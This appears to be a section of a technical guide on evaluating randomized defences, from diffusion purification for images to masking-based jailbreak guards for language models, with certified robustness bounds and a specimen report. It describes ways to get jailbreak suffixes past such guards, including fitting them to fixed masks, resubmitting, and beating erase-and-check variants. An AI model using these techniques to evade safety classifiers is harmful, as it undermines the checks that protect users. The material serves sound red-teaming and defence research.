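An evaluator can also check a randomized defence by fixing its random choices, attacking the resulting deterministic version, and comparing the result with the attack on the random version. Carlini and colleagues use this check to debug attacks, because an attack that fails even with the randomness fixed probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness is what protects a defence by fixing the seeds of three image defences and attacking the fixed and random versions of each with projected gradient descent. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five noisy copies of the image. The second defence adds noise to an image, then uses a model of ordinary images to move it back towards a typical one. Its fixed and random versions had almost identical robustness,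 even with a single copy.

The third, DiffPure, uses diffusion-based purification. It adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise in many small steps, which should also remove the attacker's changes. Under attack, DiffPure was 67% accurate with the same noise every time, 83% with two alternating noise patterns, and 88% with random noise. Three alternating patterns were enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, not the randomness.

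That conclusion is doubtful, because Lucas and colleagues' attack on DiffPure was probably weak. They used the designers' published code with an attack from the AutoAttack package, and later studies found faults in both. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy without any attack at 89%. If that figure also holds for the pictures that Lucas and colleagues used, their attack on the random version had almost no effect, and a comparison based on it can't show what protects the defence.

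Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with exact gradients on a purification defence much like DiffPure. They varied which random choices the attacker knew in advance:

| Random choices known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

When the attacker knew all the noise, the defence kept only about a third of its measured robustness. The table also shows why an evaluator must fix every source of randomness. Lucas and colleagues describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the denoising steps add noise too. If they fixed only the starting noise, their deterministic version was still partly random. In a text guard, the evaluator may have to fix the masks, the model that fills the gaps and any sampling in the classifier's reasoning.

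### Attacks that fit one set of draws

One objection to the fixed-seed test is that beating the fixed guard doesn't show that the random one is weak. An attacker who knows the random draws can tailor a text to them, and that text may fail as soon as the draws change.

The attack described earlier on a guard with 11 fixed masks is an example. The attacker puts the one harmful word in a position that most of the masks hide, and the request gets past the guard every time. When the guard uses fresh masks instead, the request gets through only about 3% of the time.

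The remedy is to test each text that beats the fixed guard against newly drawn random masks. If most still get through, the random guard is weak and the earlier attack on it failed because of the noise. If most don't, the evaluator should attack a larger fixed set of masks and test again. With 101 fixed masks, almost no position is hidden in a majority of them, so the single-word trick stops working. The attack then has to find wording that beats most of the masks, and such wording is much more likely to beat new ones.

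As the fixed set of masks grows, the attack's success rate on it may fall towards the rate on fresh draws. If both rates end up low, the guard may be robust because no single text beats most draws. But each added mask also makes the search harder, so the attack may have missed such a text. The evaluator should therefore repeat the planted-weakness test with the same number of masks.

Liu and colleagues argue that purification is robust in this way. They averaged the gradients for 128 known sets of noise and changed each picture in the resulting direction. This raised the classifier's loss much less than a change designed for the specific set of noise in use. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for all noise. But they computed each direction from a single gradient step, and an attack with many steps might find a better one.

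### Purification defences under stronger attacks

The history of diffusion-based purification shows how long a weak attack can make a defence look strong. This history also matters for text because Self-Denoised Smoothing works similarly, by masking words and having a model restore them. Each row below compares two attacks on the same image defence, with the same limit on changes to the image.

| Defence and source | Weaker attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
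|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | Gradient from a numerical solver | 74.4% | Gradient through a shortened denoising process | 46.8% |
| GDMP, Lee and Kim | Substitute gradient | 75.6% | Gradient through a shortened denoising process | 24.1% |
| DiffPure, Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 1 draw each | 69.0% | 20 steps, 10 draws each | 56.0% |
| DiffPure, Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 10 draws each | 56.0% | 200 steps, 20 draws each | 48.9% |
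| DiffPure, Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack as published | 62.1% | AutoAttack after a correction | 56.3% |

The first two rows come from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). Computing an exact gradient requires working back through every denoising step, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. DiffPure's designers avoided this memory problem with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient with a numerical solver and is exact only in theory. Lee and Kim instead used fewer, larger denoising steps and computed the gradient through those directly. This gradient was only approximate, but it worked far better.

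Liu and colleagues computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. They present 56% as DiffPure's actual accuracy, where its designers had claimed 70.6%. Their own longer attack lowered it to 48.9%, so the 56% fails the doubling check as well. They also found a fault in AutoAttack's version for random defences: it counted a picture as a successful attack after a single wrong verdict. Checking each candidate 20 times and keeping the one the defence classified least accurately removed most of the gap between AutoAttack and plain gradient averaging.

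*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging gradients over all the random purifications can stall an attack even when the gradients are correct, so its attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications instead. Gradient averaging fails in a similar way against guards that choose between several models. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes purification's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and to testing each attacked picture on only one random purification. It finds that this robustness collapses once the evaluation corrects both faults and lets the attacker resubmit.

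Weak tests persist partly because strong attacks take a lot of computing time. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws on 1,024 larger pictures took Liu and colleagues about a week on eight graphics processors. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive attack that took its gradients from a substitute network and left a purification defence 69% accurate. An attack through the whole defence cut accuracy to about 20%, but took two days on two processors.

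Recent papers still use small budgets and approximate gradients. *TARO* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 88.6% under attack, based on 20 steps, 20 draws and a one-step approximation of the gradient. Because earlier figures fell, this one should be tested with a longer attack and better gradients before anyone relies on it. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses 20 steps and eight draws, and treats the purifier as the identity function when it computes gradients. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure was 81% accurate against an attack using a substitute gradient, but 47% accurate against their stronger attack. Audio may behave differently, but that gap is a good reason to test the audio defence with a stronger attack too.

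### Searching a fixed guard exhaustively

Fixing the random choices also makes a brute-force check practical, because each input then always gets the same result. Lucas and colleagues can't search every picture near the original, so they pick between one and six directions in which to change it and test a regular grid of permitted changes in those directions, with up to about half a million points. They also test random changes in the same directions and run a gradient attack restricted to them. If the grid finds successes that the gradient attack misses, the gradients are unreliable.

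They tried this on two classifiers that aren't random, an ordinary one and one with an unusual activation function that other researchers had already shown to spoil gradients. The table gives the share of vulnerable pictures that each method succeeded on, counting a picture as vulnerable if at least one method succeeded on it.

| Search method | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
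| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| Gradient attack, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| Gradient attack, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| Gradient attack, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended classifier, the gradient attack needed only 10 starts to find every vulnerable picture. On the defended one, it missed 9% of the vulnerable pictures even with 20 starts. The method can expose a bad gradient attack, but it can't show that a defence is robust, because a successful change may lie outside the slice.

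Text suits this check well because tokens are discrete. An evaluator could try 200 candidate tokens at each of two positions in a suffix, which gives 40,000 texts. With 11 fixed masks, the classifier has to judge 440,000 masked copies to find every text in the set that gets past the guard. The evaluator can then see whether the gradient-guided search, restricted to the same tokens, finds them too. With fresh masks for each verdict, collecting 20 verdicts per text would take 8.8 million copies and still leave some uncertainty about each text.

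### Protection that disappears with training

Noise can raise a defence's measured robustness by making the classifier worse. Gao and colleagues show this with an example in which each input is a single number. Half the inputs belong to a positive class centred on +1 and half to a negative class centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier labels each number by its sign, and the attacker may change the number by up to ε.

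The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ before classification. At first, the classifier still classifies inputs by their sign, although the noise has shifted them by 1 on average. Retraining it on noisy inputs moves its boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for this shift. A vote over many noisy copies then averages out the noise, so the classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one.

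Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The undefended classifier's robust accuracy is Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With ε = 1, that is 0.5/0.841, or 59.4%. For the retrained classifier, noise widens the spread from 1 to √(1 + σ²), so we divide both arguments of Φ by that factor. The table gives the results for ε = σ = 1.

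| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, very large vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Adding noise raises robust accuracy by 11 points, but the steps that restore ordinary accuracy remove the gain. Gao and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the better the classifier tolerates the noise, the less protection the noise gives.

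The last column, which follows from their formulas, makes the gain look even less useful, because the attacked classifier is right on exactly half of all inputs in every row. Robust accuracy rises only because the noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right before the attack. For a weaker attacker with ε = 0.5, noise without retraining raises robust accuracy from 82% to 86% but lowers the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack from 69% to 61%. Noise increases that share only when ε is above 1, where the undefended classifier gets fewer than half of all inputs right under attack. An evaluator of a guard should therefore count every harmful request, including those the guard missed before the attack.

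Experiments on real pictures showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations from BaRT, the image defence that Sitawarin and colleagues later attacked. Training the classifier on transformed pictures raised its ordinary accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

A designer of a masking guard may be tempted to train the classifier on masked text to recover the accuracy lost to masking. But if the trained classifier gives every masked text the same verdict as the original text, masking can't stop any attack that fools the classifier without masking. Masking can stop attacks without reducing accuracy if it disrupts only adversarial inputs. It comes close to this against GCG suffixes, which stop working when a few characters change even though the request stays readable, but not against fluent jailbreaks. The evaluator should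 rerun the attacks after any such training, because earlier results may no longer apply.

### Reading the results together

| Observation | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails on the undefended classifier | The attack has a fault, or the classifier is strong without noise | Plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it |
| Success collapses at 1% masking | The search can't cope with noisy scores | Use more draws and score candidates on the same masks |
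| Success keeps rising with more steps or draws | The attack hasn't converged | Keep increasing both, and treat the current success rate as too low |
| Success falls when the edit limit loosens | The search gets lost among more options | Start from the best text under the tighter limit |
| The guard still flags the text after the attacker replaces it with harmless text | The attack code has a fault, or the guard raises many false alarms | Check the code and measure false alarms |
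| Black-box or random search beats requests that the gradient attack can't | The gradients are poor, or the attack uses them badly | Count the best attack on each request and repair the gradient attack |
| Texts that beat the fixed guard also beat fresh draws | The guard is weak and noise was hiding it | Report the miss rate on fresh draws |
| Texts that beat the fixed guard fail on fresh draws | The attack has fitted itself to the fixed choices | Attack a larger fixed set and test again |
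| The attack fails on a large fixed set but finds weaknesses planted there | The guard may resist this kind of attack | Try other families of attack, then look for a proof |
| The attack succeeds only after the classifier has trained on noisy text | The protection depended on the classifier handling noise badly | Judge the guard by its results after training |

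## Proving a lower bound on robustness

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If the best attack gets 30 of 100 harmful requests past a guard, the guard resists at most 70, and a better attack might lower that number. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no permitted change to the text can push the smoothed score under a threshold. If the evaluator can certify 20 of the 100 requests, the true number is between 20 and 70. This range is valid only if the attack and the certificate allow the same changes.

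### The masking certificate

Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful text x with other tokens and keeps the length the same, which gives a new text x′. The guard masks each token with probability β. Write p_A for the smoothed score of the original text, g(x). The proof compares the two texts under the same mask:

1. With probability β^d, the mask hides all d changed tokens. The two masked copies are then identical, so the classifier treats them alike.
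2. With probability 1 − β^d, at least one changed token stays visible. In the worst case, the classifier flags every such copy of the original and no such copy of the altered text.
3. The smoothed score can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d.

This gives the certificate:

g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

If the guard should flag any text whose smoothed score is at least τ, the certified radius is the largest d for which the right-hand side is at least τ. This is ln(1 − p_A + τ)/ln β, rounded down.

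With the running example's masking rate of β = 0.25 and an excellent score of p_A = 0.99, the guarantee shrinks quickly:

| Tokens changed (d) | Chance that the mask hides them all | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 0.0525 |
| 3 | 1.56% | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0 |

The certified radius is 0 at a threshold of 0.5, 2 at 0.05 and 3 at 0.000046, the threshold Chen and colleagues use in the experiments below.

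The running example takes a majority vote, so its threshold is 0.5. Even a classifier that flagged every masked copy of the original (p_A = 1) would have a guaranteed score of only 0.25 after one token changed. The certificate therefore can't cover even one changed token, however good the classifier is, though the guard may still be robust.

Certifying a majority vote requires masking more than half the tokens. With a masking rate of β = 0.9 and a score of p_A = 0.95, the certified radius would be five tokens. But if a request's harm depends on three particular words, all three stay visible in only one copy in a thousand. The classifier could then hardly reach a score of 0.95 without also flagging harmless text.

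### The general argument

The same reasoning works for other kinds of noise. Chen and colleagues present it as a knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity with items of the least total value. The evaluator knows p_A but nothing else about the classifier, so the proof must hold for the worst classifier with that score. Each possible copy z has a probability under the original text, p(z|x), and another under the altered text, p(z|x′). The worst classifier flags copies whose total probability is p_A under the original text and as small as possible under the altered text.

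The greedy solution flags copies in increasing order of the ratio p(z|x′)/p(z|x) until their total probability under the original text reaches p_A. Their total probability under the altered text is the guaranteed score. With masking, there are only two groups of copies. Those that show a changed position have a ratio of 0 and a total probability of 1 − β^d under the original, and the rest have a ratio of 1. The worst classifier flags all of the first group before any of the second, which reproduces the formula above.

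No proof that uses only p_A can give a stronger bound, because the greedy procedure constructs a classifier that has this p_A and falls exactly to the bound. This classifier isn't absurd, since it simply recognises the request only by the words that the attacker replaced. A stronger certificate requires more information about the classifier, such as how sharply its score can change.

Certificates of this kind began with randomized smoothing for images. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) credits Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) with the standard certificate, which uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics that gives the same greedy rule. If the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, a change of length d leaves a score of at least

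Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With p_A = 0.99, a majority vote has a radius of 2.3σ, and any p_A above one half gives some radius. Images do better because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. Masked copies of two texts that differ in one token coincide only when the mask hides that token.

Random substitution, which replaces each token with probability β by any other token in the vocabulary, is in between. Take a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, β = 0.25 and one changed token. The copies fall into three groups:

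| What the copy shows at the changed position | Probability, original text | Probability, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.75 | 0.000005 |
| The attacker's token | 0.000005 | 0.75 |
| Any other token | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With p_A = 0.99, the worst classifier flags all copies in the first group and enough of the third to make up the remaining 0.24. The guaranteed score is 0.240005, practically the same as with masking. For d changes, the groups depend on i, the number of changed positions where the copy differs from the original, and j, the number where it differs from the attacker's version. The ratio is (a/(1 − β))^(j − i), where a = β/(V − 1) and V is the vocabulary size.

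Chen and colleagues prove that, unless β is extremely close to 1, substitution never has a smaller radius than masking at the same p_A. They also prove that this advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. In practice p_A may well be lower with substitution, because a random replacement may look like part of the text, whereas a mask shows the classifier where a word is missing.

### Certified radii of real classifiers

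Chen and colleagues prompted four chatbots to label requests safe or unsafe, and computed certificates for the resulting safety classifiers. A second model repaired each noisy copy of a request before the classifier labelled it. The test used 50 harmful requests, β = 0.1 and a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. For each request they drew one million noisy copies and used the lower end of a one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson interval as p_A. The table gives the average number of token substitutions that the certificate covers.

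| Chatbot used as classifier | Masking | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These radii depend on the very low threshold. Averaged over all but Llama 3, the masking radius was 1.64 at a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1. The last figure is zero because, when β is 0.1, the guaranteed score after one change is at most 0.1, and it reaches 0.1 only if the classifier flagged every copy of the original.

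The threshold also sets an upper limit on the radius. At 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, masking can't certify more than four changes with β = 0.1 or seven with β = 0.25, whatever the classifier does. These limits explain the results of an experiment in which Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times within the prompt, which should make the harm harder to remove. With five repetitions, Llama 3's average masking radius was 3.88 at β = 0.1 and 6.84 at β = 0.25, close to the limit in each case.

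The paper's highlighted figure of 6.41 tokens comes from a separate suffix setting with β = 0.25. Here the defence adds padding to the end of the prompt and applies random substitution to everything after the first ten tokens. For Llama 3, the average radius was 6.41 with substitution and 6.57 with masking, again close to the cap of seven. This radius counts replacements within the padded region and doesn't mean that the guard resists any suffix of six tokens.

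These radii also don't narrow the gap left by the same paper's attacks, in which the randomized defences still refused 62% to 88% of requests with twenty-token suffixes, because those percentages describe chatbots' refusals while the certificates describe classifiers' scores. At β = 0.25, certifying twenty changes would need a threshold below one in a trillion, so the proven lower bound against an attacker with twenty tokens is in effect zero.

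Computing the certificates took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough with little loss. Chen and colleagues' figures partly support this. Recalculating with 100,000 samples per request left the average radius unchanged, but 10,000 samples reduced it from 1.64 to 1.39. A low threshold leaves little room for error in p_A, so it needs more samples than a majority vote does.

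The 99% confidence also applies to each request separately. Over 50 requests, the chance that at least one of the lower limits is too high could be as much as 39%.

### What a low threshold asks of a deployed guard

A certificate applies to the smoothed score, but the deployed guard classifies only n copies. If a text's smoothed score is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the classifier flags about one copy in 22,000, so a guard that classifies 11 copies misses the text 99.95% of the time even though the certificate holds.

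To benefit from the certificate, the guard has to flag a text as soon as the classifier flags any copy, and it has to judge enough copies that at least one is likely to be flagged. With a smoothed score of g, detecting the text with 95% probability takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − g) copies. Judging more copies also makes a false alarm on a harmless text more likely. The last column shows the highest rate at which the classifier can flag copies of a harmless text if the guard is to raise a false alarm on that text at most 1% of the time. The first three rows continue the example with β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99.

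| Guarantee | Smoothed score | Copies per verdict | Highest tolerable false-flag rate per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token changed | 0.24 | 11 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Two tokens changed | 0.0525 | 56 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Three tokens changed | 0.0056 | 532 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Score just at the threshold | 0.000046 | 65,000 | 1 in 6.5 million |

The first row is practical. With the same 11 copies as the running example, the any-copy rule is guaranteed to catch any one-token change at least 95% of the time, while the majority vote is guaranteed to catch it only about 3% of the time. The last row isn't practical for a service that handles ordinary traffic.

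Keeping the attacker's chance of success below 5% over 1,000 tries takes only about 3.3 times as many copies as a single try does, or 36 in the first row. This guarantee holds even if the attacker sends a different text each time, as long as every text stays within the radius. An attack-based estimate can't provide this guarantee, because the estimate applies only to the texts that the attack found.

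Chen and colleagues chose their threshold by running the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless prompt. When the classifier flagged none of a prompt's copies, the 99% upper limit on that prompt's false alarm rate was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They acknowledge that they used the same prompts to choose and check the threshold, so the result doesn't establish a false alarm rate for other text.

Such a guard could also raise false alarms in deployment. The threshold is both the lowest score that the certificate guarantees for a harmful text and the highest score that the calibration allows for a harmless one. At 65,000 copies per verdict, a harmless prompt at that upper limit would set off an alarm 95% of the time. Ruling this out would require testing about 20 million copies of each harmless prompt without a single flag.

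### Erase-and-check

Adding text can't remove the original request, so a defence can get a much stronger guarantee against suffixes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes such a defence, called erase-and-check. The guard runs a safety classifier on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of these versions.

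If the attacker appends at most d tokens to a request, one of the shortened versions is the request itself, so the guard catches the attacked prompt whenever the classifier would have caught the request alone. The certified detection rate therefore equals the classifier's ordinary detection rate, which an evaluator can measure without running any attack. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a small model trained for the task detected all 120 it was tested on, though its true miss rate could still be 2.5%. With up to twenty tokens erased, the guard passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the small model.

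Shortening a harmless prompt can cause a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill" after a few deletions. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the small model on shortened harmless prompts.

The amount of computing depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Suppose a harmful request has forty tokens and the attacker adds twenty:

- **At the end:** the guard makes 21 checks.
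- **As one block anywhere:** it has to try erasing every block of up to twenty tokens, which takes about 1,000 checks.
- **Scattered anywhere:** it has to try every set of up to twenty tokens, and there are more than four quadrillion of them.

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues tested the small model with up to six erasures, which took 28 seconds per prompt.

Kumar and colleagues' randomized variant, RandEC, checks the full prompt and a random selection of the shortened versions. Against twenty-token suffixes from GCG, the small model alone detected none of the attacks. Checking 30% of the shortened versions raised detection above 90%. Kumar and colleagues point out that RandEC has no certificate, since it may skip the version in which exactly the adversarial suffix has been removed.

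A weaker guarantee still holds. If the guard checks each shortened version with probability 0.3, it checks the bare request 30% of the time, so it catches at least 30% of the requests that the classifier recognises. Any detection above 30% depends on the suffix failing once it loses a few tokens. As described, the attack targeted the classifier only on the complete prompt. A suffix that also worked on every partly erased version would get past RandEC 70% of the time, and would almost always succeed at least once in five tries. An evaluator should therefore attack RandEC with a loss averaged over the shortened versions before relying on the 90% figure.

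However much computing is available, the full method guarantees only that added tokens can't hide a request that the classifier recognises as harmful. An attacker can also word the request so that the classifier doesn't recognise it. This is consistent with the audit by Pratap and colleagues, in which fluent role-play prompts succeeded about as often against erase-and-check as against no defence.

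### Guarantees that assume fragile attacks

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack's suffix is fragile. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and only then. The chance that one altered copy defeats the attack is then the chance that the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of s characters, and noise that replaces M characters, this is approximately

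α = Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), where i runs from k to the smaller of M and s.

(The exact formula accounts for the chance that a random replacement matches the original character.) The binomial sum for a vote then uses α to give the probability that the whole defence works.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that attacks always fail once enough characters are changed, using GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success fell gradually as they changed more characters and didn't reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, their fitted curve is 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed, so about 4% of attacks still work after six changes. They call the original guarantee overly conservative, but this assumption makes it too optimistic.

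They instead assume that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed, which they call (k, ε)-unstable. The lower bound on α is then the sum above multiplied by 1 − ε. In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the noise replaces 24. On average, about ten of the replaced characters are in the suffix, and at least six are 98% of the time. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 93%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for a defence that works 95% of the time, but by their formula two copies give 99.5% and ten give 99.998%.

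Those figures are too good to trust, because they come from putting an average over many suffixes into the binomial sum, which applies to one text at a time. If one suffix in twenty survives the noise every time and the rest never do, extra copies don't help and the defence can't stop more than 95% of suffixes. The evaluator needs to estimate ε separately for each suffix.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step to SmoothLLM. Their defence disrupts each copy with random character or word changes, then rectifies it with an operation such as spell-checking, translation or paraphrase. The chatbot answers every repaired copy, and the defence takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If α is the chance that the chatbot refuses one copy, they show that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

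α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)),

where N is the number of copies. (Here ε is the failure rate of the whole vote.) This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, it requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial sum requires only about 0.70.

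The theorem is correct for any vote of this kind, but it doesn't establish how large α will be against a new attack. To link α to the amount of noise q, Lin and colleagues assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq and call L a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant normally limits how fast a function can change. Their inequality instead requires refusals to rise at least in proportion to the noise, which needn't be true of a fluent jailbreak. They also argue that the repair step helps because it changes the prompt further, but it could equally restore the attack, as Pratap and colleagues suspect happened when a model filled the gaps in role-play prompts.

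Each of these three guarantees depends on how the attack behaves, so none is a certificate in the sense used for masking. Chen and colleagues also computed a certificate in that sense for character noise like SmoothLLM's, again at the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. It covers an average of 2.25 to 3.84 characters, depending on the classifier, while the suffixes in the analyses above are about 100 characters long.

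### Edits and meaning

A radius counts changed tokens, but a request can become harmless after one token changes or remain harmful after forty do. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a request harmless. A request that needs both a harmful action and a target has K = 2, so a guard that kept flagging it after every two-token change would wrongly flag some harmless requests. The largest sensible radius is therefore K − 1, which they estimated by hand to average 2.12 across their 50 requests.

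Masking stays within this limit if the classifier never flags copies in which all K tokens are hidden. The mask produces such copies with probability β^K, so p_A is at most 1 − β^K and the certified radius is always below K. A larger radius suggests that the classifier flags text after the harm has been removed. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in the masked words, the average masking radius for Llama 3 rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the estimated limit. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request from the surrounding words, even where the attacker had replaced the important ones.

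A defence against suffixes that masks everything after the first ten tokens has an infinite radius, because changing the masked text has no effect. The guard would then flag a dangerous question followed by "do not answer this", even though the full prompt may be harmless, and erase-and-check has to flag it too. An evaluator who sees a large radius against suffixes should therefore test the guard on harmful requests that an added sentence has made harmless.

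Paraphrases fall outside all these radii. Rewording a forty-token request may change thirty tokens, while the certificates for whole prompts cover about two. Even very small edits can fall outside. The masking certificate compares texts position by position, so inserting one word at the start shifts every later token and counts as changing nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues don't certify against insertions or deletions. Erase-and-check handles insertions but not substitutions, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attack that misspells one important word.

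Synonym certificates, such as those of *SAFER* and *CluCERT*, take more account of meaning. Replacing words with random synonyms, as *SAFER* does, produces the same two groups of copies as masking. Synonym certificates cover an attacker who swaps words for near-equivalents, but not one who rewrites the sentence or hides the request in a story.

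## Reporting a robustness claim

A customer can learn little from a claim that a guard has "2% attack success" unless the developer also reports how strong the attack was, how many tries it had and what counted as success. Another evaluator would need the same details to repeat the test.

### A specimen report

The table lists what a report should contain, with a fictional entry for the running example. The guard in that example masks a quarter of the tokens in each of 11 copies and takes a majority vote. The test covers the guard alone, with no chatbot behind it.

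| Item | Why it matters | Specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness and seed | An attacker who can predict or set the seed can search offline for a text that passes | Masks each token independently with probability 0.25. The server makes fresh draws for every verdict, and the attacker can neither see nor set the seed |
| Verdict rule | Changing the copies or the threshold changes both misses and false alarms | 11 copies; flags the text if the classifier flags at least 6 |
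| False alarms | A guard that flags everything misses nothing | 9 of 6,000 ordinary prompts (0.15%; interval 0.07% to 0.28%) and 15 of 250 difficult harmless prompts (6%; 3% to 10%) |
| Attacker's access | An attacker who sees more can search better | Code, weights and scores, but not future masks |
| Permitted edits | The claim covers only these changes | Up to twenty tokens after the request; free rewriting tested separately |
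| Attack effort | A short or noisy search makes any guard look strong | 500 steps, 64 draws per averaged gradient, 2,048 classifier calls per step to score candidates, 2 restarts; 819 million scoring calls in all |
| Retry budget | A small miss probability adds up over many tries | 10 verdicts per request, with results for other budgets below |
| Definition of success | The same verdicts can give very different rates | At least one miss within the retry budget, on a text that is still harmful |
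| Judge | The judge's mistakes change the success rate | A separate language model at temperature zero; two people checked every text that the guard missed |
| Requests and repeats | Repeats can't make up for too few requests | 400 distinct requests, unused in development; 100 fresh verdicts on each final text |
| Intervals | A small difference may be luck | 95%, from one success rate per request |
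| Undefended classifier | The attack should work when masking is off | The same attack, tuned to the unmasked classifier, beat it on 71% of requests (67% to 75%) |
| Deterministic counterpart | It separates the effect of fresh draws from the effect of masking | 20 sets of 11 fixed masks, with results averaged |
| Diagnostic checks | They help to tell a strong guard from a weak attack | Doubling steps and draws on 50 requests raised ten-try success by one point; the attack found 46 of 50 planted weaknesses |
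| Attacks that failed | The next evaluator can avoid or improve them | Random suffix search and reinforcement learning beat no request that the main attack had missed |
| Proven lower bound | It limits how much a better attack could achieve | None: with this masking rate, a majority vote can't certify even one changed token |

The report should also show how the attacker's success grows with the number of tries. The next table gives 95% intervals in brackets. In every column except the fourth, the attacker submits the same text each time.

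| Tries | Suffix, fresh masks | Suffix, fixed masks | New suffix each try, fixed masks | Free rewriting, fresh masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% (1.5–2.6) | 2% | 2% | 14% (11–17) |
| 10 | 11% (8–13) | 2% | 10% | 27% (23–31) |
| 100 | 23% (19–28) | 2% | 22% | 39% (34–44) |
| 1,000 | 28% (24–33) | 2% | not tested | 45% (40–50) |

The evaluator collected only 100 verdicts per text, so the last row is an estimate from the share of masked copies that the classifier flagged. A real report should mark such estimates clearly.

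The columns for fixed masks use texts from the attack on the random guard. Fixing the random choices stops an attacker from succeeding by resubmitting the same text, as Lucas and colleagues found for images, but here the attacker can get around this by using a new suffix for each try. An attacker who knew the fixed masks could also tailor a suffix to them, which would need a separate test.

### From a weak claim to a supportable one

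The "2% attack success" in the weak claim is the top left figure in the second table. It is correct for an attacker who appends a suffix and tries once. A reader who put 2% into the retry formula would predict 18% success at 10 tries and 87% at 100, but the true figures are 11% and 23%.

As before, a minority of the requests cause nearly all the misses. In the fictional data for the suffix attack, the classifier flags 95% of the masked copies on 288 requests, 80% on 60, 70% on 32 and 60% on 20. Publishing this spread, or the number of misses for each request, lets readers work out the attack's success rate for a retry budget that the evaluator didn't consider.

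A claim that these results can support is longer:

> One attacker had the guard's code and weights, and could append up to twenty tokens to a harmful request and submit the result ten times. This attacker got 11% of 400 requests past the guard (95% interval 8% to 13%). An attacker who could reword the whole request got 27% past it. The guard flagged 0.15% of ordinary prompts.

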